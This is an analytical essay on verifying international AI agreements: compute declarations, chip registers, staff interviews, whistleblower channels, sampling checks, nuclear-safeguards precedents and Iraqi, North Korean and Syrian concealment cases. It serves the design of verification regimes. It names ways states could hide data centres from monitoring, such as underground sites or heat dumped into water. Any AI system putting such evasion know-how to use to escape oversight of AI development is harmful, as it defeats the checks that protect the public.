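# Declarations, interviews and whistleblower channels for verifying AI development

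## What verification needs from people

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreed rule. A rule on AI development might cap the size of any training run, require safety tests before a company releases a powerful model, or halt work on a model whose risks nobody can manage. The verifier is the body that checks compliance, such as an international inspectorate, another state, a regulator or an appointed auditor. The inspected party is the state or company whose compliance is in question. The verifier's job ends with a finding. Enforcement, which means responding to a violation, is usually left to others. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes the same separation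 between verification and enforcement for AI.

States want verification because a limit that only one side keeps can leave that side worse off. Suppose a careless developer's system could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. A government that restricts only its own companies still faces that danger from systems built elsewhere, and it has also weakened its own industry. Rival states may therefore refuse to sign an agreement they cannot check.

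### Why the rules count chips

A verifier needs something to count, usually compute, which can mean the computing capacity a developer owns or the computing work it does. Training work is measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Baker and colleagues considered tracking electricity, algorithms or data instead, but electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up so little physical space that a developer can keep them almost anywhere. High-end AI chips are specialised, and frontier work takes thousands of them running for months, which is how the paper defines "large-scale". By early 2025 the leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips.

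Any threshold of this kind misses small models and powerful models run on only a few machines, and Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model might be dangerous without running at scale. Chips and algorithms also improve, so a fixed limit gets easier to break in secret every year. Counting chips can therefore help monitor the frontier for a while, but it can't permanently keep people from developing a given capability.

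A state that has signed an agreement to limit large-scale AI development might declare 1,000,000 H100-equivalents in ten data centres (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip) and hide another 100,000 at a site where 300 people work. The hidden site would have only a tenth of the declared capacity, but it could still support a large training run. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number formats common in training, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of that speed for ninety days would complete about 3 × 10^26 operations (FLOP). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. Training runs have grown since then, but a run thirty times that size would still be a violation worth detecting.

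### Correct is not the same as complete

The state's list of ten data centres is a declaration, a formal statement by the inspected party of its relevant facilities, chips, training runs or projects. The declaration may be correct, meaning that the buildings exist, the chip counts match and the workloads are described accurately. But it is incomplete, because it leaves out an eleventh data centre that should be on it. An inspector could check all ten listed sites and find nothing wrong without learning about the missing one.

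Baker and colleagues base their framework on this distinction and divide it into four tasks. To check correctness, the verifier has to establish that the declared work happened as described and that it obeyed the rules, since an honest declaration can describe a forbidden training run. To check completeness, the verifier has to rule out secret work on declared chips and the existence of secret chips. If the verifier succeeds at all four tasks, the only large-scale violation still possible is one made up of small violations in several places.

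A rational cheat looks for the weakest of the four. Suppose a verifier would catch 95% of false workload descriptions but only 20% of hidden sites. Against a state that knows this, the regime's detection probability (the chance that a violation produces evidence the verifier notices and believes) is about 20%, however good the rest of the regime is. The state in the example picks the hidden site, where devices probably help least.

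Technical monitoring means evidence from devices: logs that chips keep of their own activity, taps on the cables between chips, power sensors, cameras and satellite images. Most of these work only where somebody has installed them, so they can't cover sites the verifiers don't know about. Satellites and infrared cameras can search more widely, but Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade them, such as building underground, pumping waste heat into a large body of water, or placing the data centre inside a power plant. Even at a known site, it is hard to tell what the chips are being used for. A power reading shows that they are busy, but two workloads with different purposes can draw similar power. Secure chip logs or network taps could in principle reveal much more about a workload's purpose by exposing the code and data themselves, but versions that could withstand a hostile state do not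 exist yet. Devices also don't record intent, so if a training run exceeds its limit by 3%, the log will look the same whether an engineer miscalculated or a minister gave an order.

### The organisation, the employee asked, the employee unasked

People know some of what the devices miss. Their knowledge reaches a verifier by three routes, which differ in who speaks and why.

An organisation makes a declaration, through whoever signs for it, because a treaty or reporting law requires it to. It knows more than anyone else about its own chips and projects, but it also has the strongest reason to leave something out. In a verification interview, an employee answers the verifier's questions under agreed rules on who may be questioned and about what. The verifier chooses the questions but must first know whom to ask. An insider who uses a whistleblower channel has seen something and decided to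 report it without being asked. The verifier doesn't control who comes forward or what they report, and depends on the insider's conscience, grievance or hope of a reward, and on whatever protection the law gives against retaliation.

The difference matters a lot for the hidden site, which the declaration omits. Interviews at the ten declared data centres will mostly reach people who have never heard of it, and none of the 300 people who have are on any list the verifier holds. Any of those 300 could report it, and so could others. Wasil and colleagues count contractors and local residents among potential whistleblowers. If nobody reports anything, the strength of that silence as evidence depends on how likely it was that somebody would have spoken.

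Espionage, press leaks and ordinary audits resemble these methods but differ from them. In espionage, an intelligence service secretly recruits or intercepts a source outside any agreement, and often cannot show its evidence to third parties without exposing the source. A press leak reaches the public through a journalist, whereas the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues have in mind are narrow and non-public, partly because an AI company's staff know trade secrets that no state wants published. An ordinary audit checks whether records are in order and controls work, usually for a client who has given access to its books. An auditor may read declarations, question staff and even act as the verifier, but a routine audit starts from the records the client provides, so it is unlikely to find a site that the client has left out of them.

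### Six layers, three of them made of people

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six "layers". Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully built, could cover all four verification tasks on its own, so each further layer adds redundancy. Declarations are the claims that the layers test, and are not among the six.

| Layer | Draws on | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
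| Security features in AI chips | Activity records made by the chip itself | Fullest view of what chips do | Unsolved technical problems; untrusted suppliers; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, compared with declared use | Fit existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Readings such as power use, plus checks that declared work is reproducible | Fit existing chips | Probably need separate trusted computers for the analysis |
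| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report unasked | Simple, with precedents, ready to set up | Depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices |
| Interviews | Staff who answer questions | Simple, with precedents | Depend on accomplices' ability to lie undetected |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Precedents; one state may manage alone | More adversarial; third parties struggle to check it |

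The RAND working paper judges that the three personnel layers could give some assurance with little preparation, whereas a capable state could probably get around the chip and sensor layers until a good deal of research succeeds. But it calls the effectiveness of all three personnel layers unclear. That seems right, and the evidence could hardly support a stronger conclusion. The framework rests on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and the authors' own analysis. The paper had not been through formal peer review, and nobody has tried the layers on a real AI agreement.

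The paper also calls the six layers "largely independent", which is harder to accept for the human ones. Chip logs and employee testimony fail for different reasons, but interviews and whistleblower channels can both fail if the state has convinced its 300 employees that talking to a foreigner means prison. Baker and colleagues also doubt that personnel methods would be robust against small-scale uses of AI, which need few people. A state that understood this would keep its hidden workforce as small as the work allows.

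### Whose consent is needed

Wasil and colleagues divide up the field differently, by whose permission a method needs. Of their ten methods, five count as "national technical means", which a state can use without the suspected state's approval. The phrase comes from arms control, where it usually brings satellites to mind, but the authors put whistleblowers in this group, next to remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Interviews fall under inspections of AI developers, which are "access-dependent": the suspected state has to let the inspectors in. (The two remaining methods rely on special hardware in the chips.)

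A government can end interviews by expelling every inspector, but one of its engineers can still walk into a foreign embassy to report what they know. Whistleblowing could therefore continue after the government withdraws the cooperation that the rest of a verification regime depends on.

The distinction between methods that need a state's consent and methods that don't is not clean, though. Wasil and colleagues recommend that governments encourage whistleblowers with legal support, job protection, rewards and secure anonymous channels. A foreign government can pay a reward or host a channel, but it cannot protect anybody's job inside the suspected state. Without that state's consent, the insider takes the whole risk and the verifier has to wait for someone to come forward. Wasil and colleagues also note that a determined adversary might physically or digitally stop employees from making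 contact, and they suggest regular in-person conversations with staff, such as semi-structured interviews, as a remedy. Those conversations need the state's permission, so whistleblowing may depend on consent when the opponent is serious.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The closest thing the United States has to a verification arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, including internal monitoring of models and a team to check that the monitoring works. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the accord creates no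 legally binding rules. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and a board committee aims to meet by that later date to review compliance. The companies hire the auditor themselves. None of these milestones concerns declarations of chips, interviews with staff or a channel for insiders.

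Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the first session of a dialogue on AI between the United States and China in September. The two governments then announced that they would keep exchanging views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which nearly match. A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected the November talks to cover which incidents a government must report, how fast, and what follows if it does not. Such a duty would be a modest form of declaration.

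Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in mid-November. Afterwards Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gave no details of what these were or how they would apply. Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed the next session of the US-China AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unconfirmed whether that session took place.

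Neither the accord nor the dialogue is a binding international agreement, and neither has an international body to check compliance. A treaty that would need such a body looks distant. Before the Shenzhen summit, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

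## Declarations of compute and projects

A declaration gives the verifier specific claims to test. Baker and colleagues propose that organisations declare which large computing clusters they own and what they use them for. Ownership is easier to ask about, because knowing where a rival's data centres are doesn't help anyone copy its models. The list could be used to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Use is far more sensitive, because a full declaration would contain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code, which are most of what an AI company has to protect. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier's tests to run on secure hardware that receives all of this but outputs only a small result, such as pass or fail.

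Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write such duties into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans because it expects such AI to cause human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. They call these thresholds guesses and concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

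Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would give a central technical body a register of every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. The state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would be counted as working until the technical body certified their destruction, so that nobody could declare working chips broken and use them elsewhere. Before a supervised run, the state would report the code, the data and the expected FLOP, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

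Declarations of chips and training runs don't cover everything a treaty might limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. A register with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would miss that work. Scher therefore proposes that organisations and individuals likely to do forbidden research declare themselves and file their research plans in advance.

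| Entry | What it could contain | What a verifier could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Type, number, serial numbers, location | Manufacturers' sales records, a count on site |
| Data centres | Address, capacity, planned extensions | Satellite images, electricity supply |
| Training runs | Code, data, expected FLOP, dates | Chip-hours used, a partial re-run |
| Projects | Research plans and their purpose | Code changes, meeting notes, released products |
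| Staff | Names, roles, employers | Payrolls, interviews |

### How nuclear inspectors use a declaration

Nuclear inspectors have worked from declarations for more than fifty years. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. These agreements follow a model that the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved in 1971.

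The procedure begins with a baseline. The state reports all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, and the IAEA builds a single inventory from that report and sends inspectors to check it. Updates follow. The state reports each month's changes in stock within another 30 days, and it describes the layout and capacity of every facility. It also has to take a physical inventory from time to time, which allows a simple consistency check:

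material unaccounted for = opening stock + increases − decreases − closing stock as counted

IAEA inspectors can ask about a gap without suspecting anyone. They also look for differences between the sender's and receiver's records of a shipment, and random sampling keeps the work manageable. When something doesn't fit, the agency can ask the state to expand on or clarify its report, and the state must answer. If the answers are inadequate, the agency can seek a special inspection, which may cover places outside routine inspections. This extra access requires the state's agreement, and disputes over it go to the agency's board.

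Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they can be counted exactly. Uranium in a processing plant is often a powder or a gas, so some measurement error is inevitable. But a state that wants to make a bomb from declared uranium has to take it out of its declared use, usually by moving or processing it, whereas a chip can be used to break the rules without leaving its rack. An AI verifier therefore needs to account for chip-hours as well as chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this "compute accounting" would work. The data centre keeps a registry of its jobs, and the verifier tests the registry, for instance by re-running parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours still unexplained are too few for a violation.

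The amount of compute left unexplained has to be very small. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available in ninety days. If the verifier confirms 97% of them, about 6.5 million are left. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that is enough for roughly 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or nine times the limit in the MIRI draft.

The 1971 model was much better at testing correctness than completeness, because routine inspectors go only to agreed points in declared facilities. Since the early 1990s the IAEA has held that it must also look for undeclared material, though some states have disputed its authority to do so. The Additional Protocol, whose model text the board approved in 1997, gave the IAEA more information and access. States that accept the protocol file an expanded declaration that, according to the IAEA, covers all aspects of their nuclear fuel cycle activities. It includes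 general plans for the next ten years and imports and exports of certain equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The trade entries are useful because another country should have its own record of the same shipment. Inspectors can also request access to resolve a question about correctness and completeness.

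Two fixes to nuclear safeguards carry over quite directly to AI. The first concerns timing. States used to send preliminary design information 180 days before nuclear material entered a new facility, but under a rule the IAEA's board approved in 1992, they send it as soon as they decide to build. An AI treaty could likewise require a report when a company commits to a data centre, long before the chips arrive. The second concerns exemptions for states with very little nuclear material, which under an older protocol filed no initial report and did not have to admit inspectors. According to the IAEA, the board recognised this as a weakness in 2005. An AI treaty that exempted states with few chips would have the same weakness, because nobody would check how many chips those states had.

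### What a random check can find

No verifier can look at a million serial numbers. Suppose a share f of the entries on a list is false and the verifier checks n entries at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so all n miss with probability of about (1 − f)^n. The chance of hitting at least one false entry is therefore

P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of entries are false (f = 5%) and the verifier checks 60 at random (n = 60), the probability P of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. This hardly changes with the length of the list, as long as the list is much longer than the sample, so sixty checks work about as well on a million entries as on five thousand. The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of false entries. Keeping P at 95% takes roughly 3/f checks, which comes to 3,000 if one entry in a thousand is false.

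The formula assumes that an inspector who looks at a false entry recognises it. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* describes how nuclear inspectors learn to treat the chance of selecting an item and the chance of identifying a problem with it as separate quantities. If inspectors recognise only half of the false entries they see, the 95% drops to 78%. They should recognise nearly every false serial number, but could recognise very few forbidden training runs that the developer has labelled as weather simulations.

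A cheater also has no reason to spread false entries evenly across its declarations. If one of 5,000 declared jobs is false, sixty random checks have a 1.2% chance of finding it, even if that job used more compute than all the others combined. A fix is to check every very large job and sample the rest. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they group comparable items into strata and choose samples that would reveal the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly enough material for a bomb.

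Sampling entries from the list cannot detect a site that is missing from it. If a state declares ten data centres and hides an eleventh, every entry on the list is true, so f is zero, and P is zero for any n.

Verifiers would do better to sample from a list that the state did not write. Suppose chip makers' records show that 1,100,000 H100-equivalents went to a state that declared only 1,000,000, and the other 100,000 are in a hidden data centre. The verifier draws sixty serial numbers from those records and asks to see the chips. About 9% of the listed chips are in the hidden data centre, so the chance of drawing at least one of them is above 99%. The state would then have to explain where the chip had gone, and the MIRI rule on certified destruction is meant to stop it from simply claiming that the chip broke. This check fails if the state smuggled in the hidden chips or made them in a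 factory that kept false records. Still, Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips through the supply chain to work better than searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow.

### A worked check: DeepSeek-V3

A verifier can check some claims with arithmetic, without a site visit. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its model V3, which included most of the numbers that a declaration of a training run would contain. The model has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), but it uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips.

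Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to run the model forward and four to work out the corrections:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues also estimate that the run used about 3 × 10^24 operations. The reported chip-hours equal 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second.

Whether that is believable depends on the number format. An H800 can do at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy arithmetic. Its chips therefore ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak. The 8-bit figure is low but not suspicious for a run that mixed formats and moved a lot of data over slow links. A claim that all 671 billion parameters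 were active for every token would be impossible, because the chips would have had to run at three times their 8-bit peak.

A treaty has to specify how to count operations in different number formats before developers can declare their compute. DeepSeek's chip-hours allow at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP at full 16-bit speed, just under the European Union's reporting threshold of 10^25, but 1.9 × 10^25 at full 8-bit speed, well over it. No real run reaches either peak. The MIRI draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

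DeepSeek's figures for V3 are consistent with each other, but a dishonest developer could use a spreadsheet to produce false figures that agree just as well. Outsiders can check the parameter count because DeepSeek released the model, but they can't check the number of training tokens or GPU-hours.

The public dispute was mostly about what DeepSeek's figures left out. DeepSeek reported a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, including later training stages, and priced them at $5.576 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. It stated in its report that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took the $5.576 million for the cost of developing the model. The figure also excludes the computing used to develop an earlier version of R1, another DeepSeek model, whose outputs were used to help train V3. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale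 AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it couldn't discuss because of American export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the same generation, but of several types, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion. Outsiders could not verify either estimate.

Both estimates could be right without contradicting DeepSeek's training figures. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and a company that owns 50,000 chips can use 2,048 of them for one run. The dispute was about how many chips DeepSeek owned, which it had not declared to anyone.

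### What developers have to file today

The United States briefly required declarations of large computing clusters. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations. He also ordered anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 50,000 in 8-bit, and the order didn't specify which to use. The department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. The order did not set up inspections to check what companies filed.

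In the European Union, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model's training passes 10^25 FLOP or the developer learns that it will. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, the developer may base its estimate on the model's size and data, as in the DeepSeek calculation, or on chips, hours and utilisation, with an error of up to 30%. A regulator who asked for both estimates could run the DeepSeek check on every filing. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents and information, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the process usually starts with the developer's own estimate, and the law creates no register of chips that might expose an unreported training run.

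California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the office a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They do this every three months unless they notify the office of another reasonable schedule. These summaries are unusually valuable to a verifier because they cover models the public may never see, but they are hard to check. The law gives the office no right to inspect models or data centres, so a false summary will probably go unnoticed until other evidence contradicts it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a false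 statement about catastrophic risk, but the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office will assess the filings, but the act doesn't provide for routine inspections of data centres.

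A federal law could override both state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to prepare legislation that would override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their requirements, developers would be left with the voluntary accord of September 2026, which does not require them to declare chips or training runs.

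None of the current laws requires a list of chips. At best, they test whether developers accurately describe what they have chosen to report.

### More names on the form

Scher suggests that organisations capable of forbidden research periodically submit signed statements from, say, five or more employees in different divisions, each asserting that no such research is under way or planned. His model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American listed company to certify its financial reports personally, with criminal penalties for false certification. Scher counts the employee statements among the easiest of his 28 mechanisms to introduce, but expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

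The value of signed declarations depends heavily on who picks the signatories. A company with a secret project would pick five people who had never heard of it, and all five would sign in good faith. If the verifier instead draws names at random from a technical staff of 3,000, of whom 300 work on the secret project, the sampling formula applies to people. Five names include at least one insider 41% of the time, and thirty names do so 96% of the time. An insider may still sign a false declaration, and if the 300 work at a hidden site and appear on no staff list, the chance of drawing one is zero.

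Scher adds that teaching researchers the rules would strengthen attestations. That seems right, because employees who don't recognise a violation can't refuse to sign because of it.

### Do declarations bind only the honest?

Defenders of declarations argue that they constrain even a state willing to hide a data centre. Such a state will also leave it off the form, but the false form is itself a violation, and one that is much easier to prove than forbidden training. A verifier who discovers 100,000 chips would otherwise have to show what they were doing, but with a register only has to show that they aren't on it. Scher makes the same point about research plans. If every project must be registered, an unregistered one that breaks the rules means that somebody evaded the process, which is hard to explain away as a misunderstanding. Baker and colleagues would also use reporting duties to assign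 blame, since a cloud provider or host government that failed to report what it should have noticed looks complicit.

This answer holds only once somebody has found the chips. The register does little to help find an unlisted site unless there is an outside record to compare it with. It mainly makes any later discovery more significant, whether the discovery comes from a satellite, a sales ledger or an employee.

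Defenders also say that a false declaration needs accomplices, which is much truer of false entries than of omissions. To pass off a forbidden run as a permitted one at a declared site, a state needs the engineers who run the job, the people who keep the logs and whoever answers the verifier's questions to give consistent accounts through every update. But a state can leave out an eleventh data centre without anyone writing down anything false. The officials who compile the register may sincerely believe it is complete, while the 300 people who know about the missing site never see the register. A treaty could narrow this gap by placing the duty to register on whoever operates, houses or powers a large cluster, as well as on the ministry that compiles the list. The site's manager, landlord and electricity supplier would then each break a rule by staying silent.

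Personal liability is a weaker threat in a treaty between states than in company law. Sarbanes-Oxley relies on prosecutors who don't work for the company, but a government that orders an official to sign a false register also decides whether anyone prosecutes that official. I therefore expect signatures to deter false declarations more when a company reports to a regulator than when a state reports to its rivals.

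Any large declaration will also contain honest mistakes, and a cheater can pass off false entries as mistakes. The nuclear agreements let states correct some of their accounts later, and an AI register would need to allow the same. If 200 chips were missing from a register of a million, the cause could easily be sloppiness, but that could not explain 100,000 missing chips. For ambiguous cases, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier ask for clarification before moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties.

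## How declarations are falsified or left incomplete

When a declaration doesn't match the facts, the verifier has to work out why. The inspected party may have entered a false figure, left out a site or project, or chosen a definition under which an item didn't have to be listed. It may also have told the truth too late to be of much use, or made a mistake. An inspector who notices a missing chip can't tell at first which of these has happened, but different evidence exposes each one, and a mistake calls for a milder response than a lie.

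Iraq between 1991 and 2003 is the best case to learn from. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, checked what Iraq declared, and the IAEA did the same for nuclear work. Iraq filed several accounts that it called "full, final and complete". After the American-led invasion of 2003, investigators could search the country and question the officials they had in custody. Iraq's declarations can therefore be compared with a nearly complete account of its weapons programmes, which is possible in very few verification cases.

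### False entries

In 1992 Iraq declared that it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles the previous summer. The true number was 83, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), which passed on a report by UNSCOM. UNSCOM was trying to account for every missile, and Iraq wanted to conceal some of its tests and its efforts to build missiles of its own. Claiming to have destroyed six more missiles than it had helped Iraq make the totals add up. UNSCOM's experts found the discrepancy through their own analysis and Iraqi admissions.

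Iraq also lied about VX, a nerve agent. In March 1995 it declared that it had worked on VX only in the laboratory, from April 1987 to September 1988, and had given up because the product was poor. That August UNSCOM obtained Iraqi documents and concluded from them that the work had begun by May 1985, continued until December 1990 and reached industrial scale. Iraq then admitted making 65 tonnes of choline in 1990, which UNSCOM described as an ingredient used only for VX. This amount of choline was enough to make about 90 tonnes of VX.

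One false entry can make others unreliable. When Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, UNSCOM realised that Iraq had earlier declared the same munitions as chemical weapons, so UNSCOM's accounts of Iraq's chemical weapons were also wrong.

False entries are easier to expose when the work leaves a physical trace that the declarer can't edit. North Korea's first nuclear declaration, in May 1992, listed about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant in Yongbyon and sent the dust to laboratories. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 in about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. If t is the number of years since separation, the ratio of americium-241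 to plutonium-241 is roughly

ratio ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1

This is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. A single operation would have left plutonium of one age, but the samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The IAEA could not tell from the dates whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. Waste from the process would have helped it estimate the amount, and satellite images suggested that North Korea was hiding two waste sites. The agency asked for a special inspection of both in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had shown in less than a year that the declaration was false, but they never got the access they needed to correct it.

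### Sites and projects left out

Iraq's first nuclear declaration, in April 1991, left out its use of large electromagnets to enrich uranium. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq buried most of the equipment before the first inspection, then dug it up and moved it between sites by convoy. Inspectors traced it to military camps, where guards repeatedly turned them away. Once, while guards held up some inspectors at the front entrance, others photographed a convoy leaving by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The IAEA's director general later complained that Iraq began to provide information about enrichment only after the inspectors had their photographs.

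The biological programme stayed hidden for longer. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that Iraq declared in April 1991 that it had no such programme. It later admitted to a small defensive research effort, and repeated this account in a new "full, final and complete" declaration in March 1995. In fact it had built a factory called Al Hakam, which by Iraq's own later account produced about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990. Iraq eventually said it had filled 25 missile warheads and 166 bombs with biological agents, and later changed the number of bombs to 157.

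UNSCOM uncovered much of the truth about Iraq's biological weapons programme by tracing what Iraq had acquired. In autumn 1994 it tried to account for all of Iraq's imported equipment and growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. According to the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, this strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that Al Hakam made biological weapons and that other sites were involved. Checking a chip register against manufacturers' sales records is a similar method, since it also counts something that the secret work needs and that outsiders have sold. UNSCOM also asked supplier states what they knew. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that its programme had been offensive, but it still denied putting any agent into weapons and repeated the denial in a formal declaration on 4 August.

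Three days later General Hussein Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run the weapons programmes for years. On 13 August, before finding out what he would tell the inspectors, the Iraqi government invited UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, back to Baghdad, claiming that Kamel had ordered technical staff to hide information. On 17 August it withdrew the declaration it had filed less than two weeks before and admitted to the filled bombs and warheads. On 20 August, after Ekéus complained publicly that he had still received no documents, an Iraqi general sent him to a farm that the general said belonged to Kamel. A locked chicken house there held boxes containing more than half a million pages, along with microfiches, videotapes and weapon components.

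The government made its largest disclosures before the inspectors had spoken to Kamel, whom Ekéus first interviewed on 22 August. His defection seems to have prompted these disclosures mainly because the government feared what he might say.

According to UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995), Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons but kept blueprints and moulds for making missiles, and that the Special Guards were hiding two launchers. He said the claim that the documents had been hidden at his farm was a joke. When the IAEA's Maurizio Zifferero asked why Iraq had described its centrifuge project in detail but given the wrong location for it, Kamel answered that the strategy was to hide the sites. He was less accurate about some of the chemical work. He said the VX programme had ended after the war with Iran, but UNSCOM found that it had continued until the end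 of 1990. He also doubted that anyone had flight-tested chemical warheads, but Iraq admitted three such tests the following month. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and gunmen from his own clan killed him within days.

Syria's case shows that a chemical weapons declaration can stay incomplete through years of inspection. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects for the convention, then set up a team to examine the declaration. Inspectors found traces of nerve agents at a place where Syria had declared none. By the time the government fell in December 2024, Syria had amended its declaration at least 17 times, but the team had settled only seven of the 26 issues it had raised.

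The strongest evidence that Syria had held something back came from an attack in April 2017 on the town of Khan Shaykhun, where sarin, another nerve agent, killed more than eighty people. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW found the same chemical markers in samples from the town and in an ingredient from the stock that Syria had surrendered. They concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. The material Syria had declared therefore helped to show that its declaration was incomplete.

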